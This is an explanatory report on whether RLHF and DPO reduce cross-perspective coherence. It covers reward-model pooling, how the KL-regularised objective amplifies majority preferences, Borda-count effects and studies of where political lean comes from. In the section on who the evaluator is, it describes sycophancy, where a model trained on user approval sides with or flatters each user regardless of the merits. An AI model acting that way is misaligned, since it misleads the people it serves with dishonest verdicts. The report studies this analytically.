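# Does RLHF reduce cross-perspective coherence by optimising for one evaluator's approval?

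## What the question means: human feedback, evaluators and coherence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of which answer is better. It suits qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. But the judgements come from a particular group of people, and another group might well judge contested questions differently. The worry is that RLHF ties a model to one evaluator's approval, and that the model therefore treats people with other perspectives less consistently or less fairly. Whether this worry is justified depends a good deal on who the evaluator is and what counts as consistent or fair treatment.

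### How developers train a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting system continues text. If asked "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. This example comes from Nathan Lambert's textbook, RLHF Book (print edition, July 2026).

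Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them, using the same next-word objective as before, so that it learns to answer a question instead of extending it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and the SFT dataset held about 13,000 prompts. More recent SFT datasets are far larger and rely on machine-written text. The Allen Institute for AI used around a million examples for Tülu 3, an openly documented model, and these were mostly answers generated by other language models. A model can therefore pick up opinions by imitation before anyone has compared two answers.

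Preference training completes the classic three-step pipeline. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that score higher. Since late 2024, many developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The last training step for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 combined both methods, using checkable problems alongside reward models for general preferences. According to the RLHF Book, by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of such training, and their developers have not published the full details. So if a released chatbot is narrower in its opinions than the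 pretrained model it was built from, that alone doesn't show that RLHF caused the narrowing.

### From choices to a score

The network that predicts people's choices is the reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To connect such numbers to choices, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

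Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If one answer scores a point higher, the rater has a 73% chance of picking it, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%.

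To train the reward model, the developer adjusts r until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because r takes the prompt and the answer as input, but not the rater, it gives each answer a single score for all raters together, which is called a pooled reward. If 70% of the choices favour the first answer, its best-fitting lead is about 0.85 points, whether every rater picks it 70% of the time or 70% of raters always pick it and the rest never do. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies his book, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that end up in this one score, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

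Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π stands for the model in training, and E[r(x, y)] for the average score of its answers to the training prompts. π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from which preference training starts, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average, over answers that π produces, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref, and it is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. β, the KL weight, sets how heavily training penalises this divergence relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty.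 The reward model is only accurate on answers like those it has seen, and without a penalty the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The objective has an exact solution. The ideal model takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by exp(r(x, y)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and one scores a single point higher. With β at 1, the ideal model gives the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it gives it about 22,000 times as often. Real training only approximates this solution, but it too can turn a moderate lean in raters' choices into near-certainty in the model's answers. This matters for views that only a minority of raters hold.

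Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to simplify the procedure. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They rearranged the formula so that the language model's own probabilities, relative to the reference model's, serve as the score, and trained the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO and RLHF are both forms of preference training and share an objective, so an argument based on that objective applies to both.

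### What coherence across perspectives could mean

This report uses "cross-perspective coherence", which is not an established term, to cover verdict consistency, joint acceptability and range of views. Researchers can test these three properties separately, and a model can easily have one without the others.

Two flatmates have quarrelled because one washes up straight after dinner and the other leaves the dishes to soak overnight. Each separately asks a chatbot who is right. The quarrel is one of 60 two-sided disputes that Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote for their experiments in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. Others concern overhanging trees, loans and child custody.

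*Verdict consistency* means giving the same judgement on the same facts whichever party tells the story. If the washer hears that soaking is inconsiderate, the soaker should hear it too. In ordinary life, the two would tell different stories. The washer might mention that the dishes once sat there for three days, and the soaker might forget to. A chatbot that then answered them differently would have done nothing wrong. Christian and Mazor avoid this problem by including both accounts in full in every prompt. They vary only which account is labelled "My side" and which "Their side", and which comes first, producing 240 prompts from 60 disputes. The model has to answer in one word, "You" or "Them", and the researchers measure how strongly it favours one answer over the other. A model that judged by content alone would support soaking to the same degree whether it was the user's position or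 the other party's. They also examine each dispute separately, because a bias towards the user in one dispute and against the user in another would cancel in the average, even though both users had received a biased answer.

*Joint acceptability* is how far people on different sides each find the same answer fair. To test it, one would show a single answer to both flatmates. "Soak them after dinner, but wash them before bed" might satisfy both, but "soaking is inconsiderate" probably won't. Measuring joint acceptability requires asking the people concerned, whereas consistency can be measured from the model's outputs alone.

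*Range of views* covers which reasonable positions a model expresses by default, when the prompt specifies no perspective, and which it can express when asked. The default can be tested by asking the model a hundred times whether it's rude to leave dishes overnight and counting the positions it gives. Steerability is the ability to answer faithfully from a perspective that the prompt specifies. It can be tested by asking for the best case for leaving dishes to soak and checking whether someone who holds that view would recognise it as their own. A model could give only one position by default and still represent others faithfully when asked.

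A chatbot can do well on one property and poorly on another. One that always condemns soaking is consistent but narrow, and the soaker will think it unfair. One that sides with whichever flatmate is typing expresses both positions fluently, but its answers to the two flatmates contradict each other. A chatbot that always offers the compromise about washing up before bed could please both of them without ever stating either one's actual view. Another that only lists the arguments on both sides shows range but gives no verdict to check for consistency. A general finding that RLHF "reduces coherence", or doesn't, would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing which property the researchers measured.

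### Who the evaluator is

The phrase "one evaluator" is also ambiguous. It can mean the fixed population of raters whose comparisons train the reward model, or the current user.

InstructGPT is the standard example of a model trained on feedback from a fixed group of raters. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligned the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to human values more broadly. They checked whether the model had merely learned these individuals' quirks, and found that contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is reassuring about quirks but is little evidence about people with different perspectives, since most people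 would prefer an answer that follows instructions to one that doesn't. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do. An earlier OpenAI paper on the same technique, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), calls it "perilous" to judge a model with the same raters who trained it, because success only shows that the model has fitted them.

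Raters also work from instructions rather than simply reporting their own tastes. OpenAI once published its instructions for InstructGPT, which gave pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert lists it as an open question whether annotators follow such guidance or their own values. How much this matters depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators' judgements. They can extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, serve as evidence about some moral, social or other fact, or carry authority in their own right. If the ratings are an extension, forty people who all think like the designers are doing the job well, and complaints about narrowness should be directed at the designers. If they are evidence, forty like-minded people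 are a poor sample. If they carry authority, we need to ask who gave it to these forty people rather than others.

Whichever role the raters play, optimising for the approval of a fixed population should push every user towards the same view. Suppose the raters dislike soaking. The reward model then gives "soaking is inconsiderate" a high score whoever asks, so both flatmates hear it. If anything, verdict consistency rises. The range of views and joint acceptability are likely to fall, because the soaker always gets the raters' opinion.

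The current user can also be the evaluator, judging answers to their own prompt. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side and recorded their choice, and many products collect a thumbs up or down. The washer and the soaker each pick the answer that vindicates them. These votes need not cancel out in a pooled reward, because the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. A single reward model can fit both flatmates' votes by giving "you're in the right" a high score in each conversation. A language model that optimises this score will be sycophantic, meaning that it will side with or flatter the current user regardless of the merits. Optimising for approval here pushes the model towards a different view for each user, which lowers verdict consistency.

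The complaint that RLHF optimises for one evaluator's approval therefore leads to opposite predictions about verdict consistency, depending on which evaluator is meant. The first version predicts that a model's verdicts won't change with the teller, a result that would count against the second version.

Hired raters can produce the second effect as well as the first, if they judge other people's conversations and tend to reward answers that agree with the person in them. The effect depends on the pattern the score has picked up, and the raters' identity is only a clue to that pattern. Both effects can also occur in one model. It might lean towards its raters' politics when a prompt reveals nothing about the user, and towards the user's politics when the prompt does. The evaluator in a given comparison need not be human either. In a variant of RLHF, another language model makes the choices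 using a rubric written by people, so the approval belongs partly to the people who wrote the rubric and partly to whatever trained the judging model. Outsiders can rarely tell which mixture went into a commercial system. Lambert points out that the link from developers' instructions for annotators, through the data, to the model's behaviour remains largely unaudited.

### Three kinds of pluralism

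Researchers who want models to better serve people who disagree with each other mostly call their work pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, October 2026), a survey that coded 70 works, sorts the field by three aims and illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

Overton pluralism means representing the range of views on an issue that people support. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. On car-free streets, an Overton-pluralistic answer would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for keeping current access. Steerable pluralism means that a model responds faithfully to a perspective specified in the prompt, for instance that access for people with limited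 mobility comes first. Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer about as often as people in some population do. If half the residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, repeated sampling should give roughly those shares.

The terms come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which defines each one formally and acknowledges its weaknesses. Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance. Steering by group can produce stereotypes if the groups are broad. Matching a distribution means repeating harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of all people believe a common misconception, nobody wants a model that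 asserts it in half of its answers. Preference training is meant to narrow a model's answers to some extent, and the dispute is about narrowing on questions where reasonable people differ.

Wu and Bodhwani add that any claim of pluralism must name the people whose judgements define success. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that swapped the two groups' percentages would still match the overall 50–50 split. They also found that only 29 of the 70 works specified both an aim and an empirically grounded group of people. These 29 yielded 18 entries under distributional pluralism, 16 under steerable and just 4 under Overton.

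All three aims concern the range of views, whether in a single answer, on request or over many samples. None of them is the same as verdict consistency or joint acceptability, and steerable pluralism is in tension with consistency. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, the tuning of a model to one user's values, as a form of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate subject, because predicting what one person likes doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many. Their reading seems safer here, since a chatbot that agreed with each flatmate in turn could pass for well personalised. The user's request matters a lot, because a one-sided answer is good steering if the soaker wants help arguing for soaking, but sycophancy if the soaker wants to know who is right.

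## The case that pooled approval favours one view

The argument that RLHF favours one view is most precise when the evaluator is a fixed population of raters and the developer pools their choices. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, state that preference training can amplify a slight majority among annotators into a strong preference for the majority's view. Raters disagree about which answer is better, but the reward model fits one score to all their choices. Optimisation then enlarges small differences in that score until the view with the lower score almost disappears from the model's answers. Nobody seriously doubts that raters disagree, and the enlargement follows from a formula. A critic therefore has to ask how closely real training follows the formula, and whether the view that wins is the majority's.

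### Disagreement that the data don't explain

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from early RLHF projects at OpenAI and Anthropic, even with trained raters. Some of this disagreement comes from noise or from the instructions, not from different perspectives. For one public preference dataset, Anthropic asked raters to pick the more helpful answer in one group of comparisons and the more harmless answer in another, so two people with identical values could label the same pair in opposite ways.

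Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call all of these causes *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The rater's identity is one example. If u(a, z) is how much a rater values answer a in context z, the reward model receives a but not z, so it has to average over z somehow.

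Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users, most of whom come from high-income families, which answers they find helpful. Most would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps high-income users slightly, but low-income users lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

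A choice between two answers records which one a user prefers, but not by how much. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and value the other content 1 point more, while the remaining 20% value the Pell Grant information 20 points more. Averaged over all users, the Pell Grant information is 3.2 points ahead, but 80% of users choose the other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on users' utilities would recover the average if a developer could get users to report those utilities.

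The example depends on the prompt not revealing the student's income. If she writes that her parents can't afford tuition, the reward model can learn to score the Pell Grant answer higher for her. But when prompts don't reveal which group a person belongs to, analysing the pooled choices afterwards won't recover the groups. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the theory, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report a proof that choices between two answers can't identify the different types of annotator behind them. Identifying the types requires rankings of three or more answers.

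### How optimisation enlarges a small lead

The exact solution of the RLHF objective follows in a few steps. For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers y. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

Dividing the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

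π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* maximises the objective. In *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

For any two answers A and B, Z cancels out of the ratio:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

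If A and B are the only two answers and a share p of raters prefers A, the best-fitting reward gap between them is ln(p / (1 − p)). The trained model's odds of giving A are then the reference model's odds multiplied by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β), where p / (1 − p) is the raters' odds of preferring A.

In the flatmates' quarrel, suppose 60% of raters prefer "soaking is inconsiderate" (A) to "soaking is fine" (B), and the reference model gives the two equally often. The reward gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41 points. At β = 1, the ideal model gives A in 60% of its outputs, matching the raters' split. At β = 0.1, the odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the model gives A in 98% of its outputs even though 40% of raters preferred B. The table gives A's share of outputs for this and other cases.

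| Raters who prefer A | Reference model's share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the 80–20 case, which matches the Pell Grant example, the minority's answer appears about once in a million outputs at β = 0.1. Even with a 51–49 split, the majority's answer makes up 98% of outputs if β is small enough.

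Lambert describes current practice as using a small fixed β and gives 0.05 as the setting in one open codebase. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, treat 0.001 as common, and at that setting a lead of 0.1 points makes one answer roughly 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. But β means little on its own, because only the ratio of reward to β enters the formula. Halving both β and every score would produce the same model. The percentages in the table hold for scores on the scale that the Bradley–Terry fit produces, so a project that rescales its scores afterwards would need a different table.

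The formula covers individual answers, but the argument is about views, and a view can be worded in thousands of ways. A view's share of the output is the sum over all its wordings, and when β is small, the few highest-scoring wordings supply nearly all of that sum. If raters reward tact as well as agreement, a tactful defence of soaking could outscore a blunt attack on it and take most of the output, despite the 60% majority against soaking. So the majority view can crowd out its rival only if its highest-scoring answers beat the rival's, which a higher average score doesn't guarantee.

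### Preference collapse and mode collapse

In the third row of the table, most raters prefer A but the model rarely gives it. The reference model gave A only 10% of the time, and at β = 1 a reward gap of 0.41 points raises that to just 14%. The model's narrowness comes from its earlier training, and the KL penalty preserves it. Lowering β makes A more likely, but can overshoot. The two answers become equally likely at β ≈ 0.18, A reaches the raters' 60% at about 0.16, and by 0.1 it is at 86%. Developers normally use one β for all questions, but the reference model leans differently on each, so no single value solves the problem.

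Xiao and colleagues mainly criticise this inherited bias. They point out that it would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences perfectly, and that replacing KL with other standard measures of divergence doesn't remove it. In extreme cases it becomes what they call *preference collapse*, where the model virtually disregards minority preferences. This can happen without a penalty, because the ideal model then always gives the top-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. It can also happen with a penalty, because an answer that the reference model almost never gives will stay rare however many raters like it.

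To see how common extreme leans are, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for one answer over the other was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. The researchers suspect that length is responsible. A language model computes an answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so longer answers generally have far lower probabilities. This weakens the finding as evidence about minority opinions, because a reference model may give a two-line answer a much higher probability than a two-paragraph one even when both express the same view.

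GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reach a broader conclusion from the same formula. They define a good outcome as one in which every high-reward answer has a high probability, and prove that the standard objective often has no such solution. If rewards differ and β is low, almost all of the probability goes to the top-scoring region. If two answers earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. The second result applies to training on checkable problems, where every correct answer earns the same reward, so the probability of an unusual correct solution never rises relative to that of a common one. Both results describe a model that optimises the objective perfectly, so better optimisation wouldn't help. In a toy simulation with two good answers, the researchers used their formula to predict that the model would switch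 from the more familiar answer to the higher-scoring one at β ≈ 0.13, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a formal result that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which appears to contradict this. The disagreement is mostly about what "collapse" means. As long as the penalty's weight β is above zero and the reference model gives every answer some chance, every answer keeps some chance after training, so the model can't collapse in the strict sense of giving only one. But a view could still become so rare, appearing once in a million answers, that a user would almost never see it.

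Researchers similarly disagree about the cause. Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward and treats the penalty as only resisting that pressure. Each seems right about a different part of the table. The reference model keeps A down at 14%, and the reward pushes it up to 98%.

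### How closely real training follows the formula

The derivation assumes that the network can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one, but neither assumption holds exactly. Developers often stop training early, which leaves the model between the reference model and the optimum. Xiao and colleagues accept that this reduces the bias, but note that training still moves the model toward the same biased target. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to where it started, even without a penalty. Both effects make real training change the model less than the formula predicts.

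A network's limited capacity may have the opposite effect. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that only mark an answer as valid or not. To keep all the valid answers in their original proportions, the network would have to coordinate its probabilities at every word, which it may be unable to do. Concentrating on a handful of valid answers is much easier and earns nearly the same reward. A smaller β then makes the model concentrate on fewer and fewer answers, well beyond what the formula implies. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction and does not estimate the size of the effect for a chatbot trained on raters' opinions.

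Some recent training omits the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it, and the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. With β at zero, the ideal model gives only top-scoring answers. Lambert describes the change mainly in reasoning and tool use, where the reward often comes from an automatic check. Rewarding a model because its program runs, for example, does not amplify a majority opinion. Minority views would be most at risk if a developer also dropped the penalty when training on preferences about contested questions.

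### Preference matching as a remedy

If the trouble lies in the objective, a different objective might fix it. Xiao and colleagues propose *preference matching*. They start from the model they want, one that gives each answer in proportion to exp(r(x, y)), and work backwards to the penalty that would produce it. This leads to a differential equation whose solution, apart from terms that don't affect the result, is the negative logarithm of the model's own probability. Training then maximises

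E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)]

Averaged over answers, the second term is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more widely. The formula no longer includes the reference model, so if 60% of raters prefer A, the ideal model gives A 60% of the time, whether the reference model gave it 10% or 90% of the time.

But the reference model had also kept the text readable. Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) allows an astronomical number of strings, nearly all meaningless, and the new term encourages the model to spread probability over the meaningless ones too. OPT-1.3B trained this way reached a perplexity of about 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model's text is, and readable prose generally has a low value. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only to answers whose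 probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. Eligibility still depends on the reference model, so a view that it almost never expresses may not qualify.

The results are encouraging but modest. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this conditional version reduced the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57. At β = 0.1, the best result was 1.33, against 1.53 for standard RLHF. In the run that reached 1.57, however, perplexity worsened from 4.82 to 5.64 and average length grew from 108 to 254. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so by that measure the outputs became less diverse. The experiments tested agreement with a reward model, and no group of people judged whether the model had regained their view.

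GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make every answer above a quality threshold equally likely. If both verdicts on soaking cleared the threshold, each would appear in half of the outputs, whereas preference matching would split them 60% to 40%. Which is better depends on whether the model should reflect how many people hold a view. Both methods still use scores from pooled choices, and a view that most raters dislike might never clear the threshold.

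### Why the majority's favourite can lose

With only two answers, the one that more raters prefer always gets the higher score, but with three or more, it may not. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

The reason is fairly simple. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the data as well as it can, the total win rate that it predicts for each answer equals the total in the data:

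Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

where b runs over the other answers. The left side rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The individual predictions can still be wrong. Only the totals have to match.

Suppose raters compare three answers to the flatmates: "soaking is inconsiderate" (A), "soak them after dinner, but wash them before bed" (B), and "soaking is fine" (C). The ranking is A > B > C for 60% of the raters and B > C > A for the other 40%.

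| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: inconsiderate | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: compromise | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C: fine | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The compromise, B, gets the highest score, even though a majority ranks A first, so A would win a straight vote against either rival. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.31 points ahead of A. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters would choose B over A, when 60% would choose A. Optimisation then enlarges B's lead, as it would any other. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, B makes up about 51% of outputs at β = 1. At β = 0.1, B makes up about 95% and A less than 5%.

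Pooling can therefore still favour one view, but not necessarily the majority's first choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement. But it also notes that Borda can pass over an answer that most people rank first, or one that beats every rival head to head. This might be a reasonable trade-off for a chatbot, since joint acceptability could rise even as the range of views shrinks. In the Pell Grant example, which has only two options and one large group, Borda picks the majority's preferred option.

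The winner also depends on which answers the raters compared. If C had not been in the pool, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40 and taken the top score. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can exploit this. If the 60% pretended to like the compromise, B, least by reporting A > C > B, B's average win rate would drop to 0.4, C's would be 0.5, and A would win. This would take some coordination, which hired contractors have little reason to attempt, but users who know that their votes shape a product might try it.

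### What the Borda result assumes

The theorem requires unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from all the answers, and a reward function that can take any shape. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that real reward learning has few comparisons per prompt and must use a network that generalises across prompts. A network trained on one comparison about dishes will score other answers about dishes partly by their resemblance to what raters liked elsewhere, so its ranking may differ from the Borda ranking in ways nobody has worked out for a commercial system. Developers also usually sample both answers from the SFT model instead of uniformly, so a view the SFT model rarely expresses appears in few comparisons.

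The winner also depends on how developers record the labels and which loss function they use. If a developer took a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, A would win both of its contests in the example and finish first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that standard methods often violate majority preferences, but it also cites later work showing that RLHF can respect them under a practical assumption about labelling. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that the loss determines which voting rule the reward model imitates, with Bradley–Terry corresponding to Borda. A developer who objects to the compromise winning could therefore pick another loss.

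No loss function can make a single score fit every pattern of disagreement. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A (a Condorcet cycle), and no ranking agrees with all three. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Hiring more raters therefore doesn't remove the conflict, although real opinions may well be more orderly than the proof assumes.

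These results all assume a fixed set of raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the contractors aren't representative, the trained model optimises some implicit combination of their preferences rather than society's. In the flatmates' example, replacing a quarter of the raters could turn the 60–40 split into 35–65. A and B would then swap places in a straight vote, even though the training method hadn't changed.

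## The case that preference training is not the cause, or does little harm

The formulas show what preference training does when raters lean one way on a contested question and the reward model learns that lean. Someone could accept this and still doubt that it explains why real chatbots are narrow, because the lean may predate preference training or may hardly appear in the preference data. Or they could accept that preference training narrows a model but deny that this does much harm, because the lost answers may have been poor, a single default may be legitimate, and one standard for everybody is at least consistent.

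### The lean may come from other training data

A released chatbot reflects its pretraining text, its SFT examples and its developer's written policy as well as its raters' choices. Policy alone can make a model look narrow. For example, if a developer wants a chatbot to avoid taking sides on abortion, its neutral answers reveal little about raters' views on it. Coyne argues that when a language model ranks the answers by written principles, those principles are usually specific enough to encode some of the developer's own preferences.

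Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for political leanings in the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models to classify samples of documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining data, about 6.3 in OLMo 3's SFT data and 4.5 in its DPO data. They then asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools and compared the answers with the documents' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For OLMo 3, the correlation between the model's stances and those in the training data for each stage was already about 0.91 after pretraining, then 0.96 after SFT and 0.93 after DPO.

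This suggests that the direction of the lean predates preference training. But a correlation can't show whether later training made the lean stronger, since doubling the strength of all a model's stances would leave the correlation unchanged. If the argument about pooled rewards is right, preference training should strengthen the lean, and the stances of OLMo 3's successive versions do differ in strength. Ceron and colleagues also caution that their correlations don't establish a cause.

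Earlier studies do not single out preference training as the source of models' political lean. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports that models show a lean after SFT, in some cases followed by reinforcement learning, but that pretrained models show none on average. But the pretrained models often gave incoherent or contradictory answers to political questions, so the study could have missed a weak lean. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data.

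Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, came closer to a direct test by training small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models themselves and checking their stances along the way. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. SFT had large, fast effects. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, one Llama model gave neutral answers on immigration 38 percentage points more often, and the shift roughly peaked within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive instead.

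Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two standard datasets then caused "minimal to no value drift", but their figures are less clear-cut. On one of the datasets, supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Both shifts are larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration. On abortion, no shift exceeded 13 points. SFT therefore looks like the stronger influence, but the effect of preference training was not negligible. The researchers attribute the weak effect to the data, where the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance. DPO had a much larger effect when they built pairs with opposing stances. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, similarly argue that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference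 training begins.

The best answer to all this is that preference training may have acted earlier, on a different model. Language models that have been through preference training now write much SFT data. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, and Bhatia and colleagues suggest that its tendency to give neutral, refusal-like replies explains why 72% of the relevant examples they sampled take no side. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reasoning version of OLMo 3 learned from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and that its ordinary chat version drew on several GPT models. If the raters for those older models preferred neutrality, a new model can learn it by imitation, and its own raters will appear to have played no part. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this kind of influence.

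The idea that newer models inherit their political lean from ChatGPT's answers is still a conjecture. Outsiders can't compare GPT-3.5 with a version that skipped preference training, and *The Political Preferences of LLMs* argues that it would be surprising if ChatGPT's answers made up enough of every model's training data to determine its politics. WildChat and Alpaca also shift models' politics in different directions, so machine-written data doesn't have one characteristic lean. But if the lean does come from SFT data, recruiting more diverse raters for a new model may achieve little unless the developer also changes the examples the model imitates.

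### The missing answers may have been bad ones

A pretrained model's answers vary partly because many of them are useless. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, show five answers to one question, one of which is a fragment of computer data. They argue that post-training mostly removes such material and combines what is useful into one longer answer.

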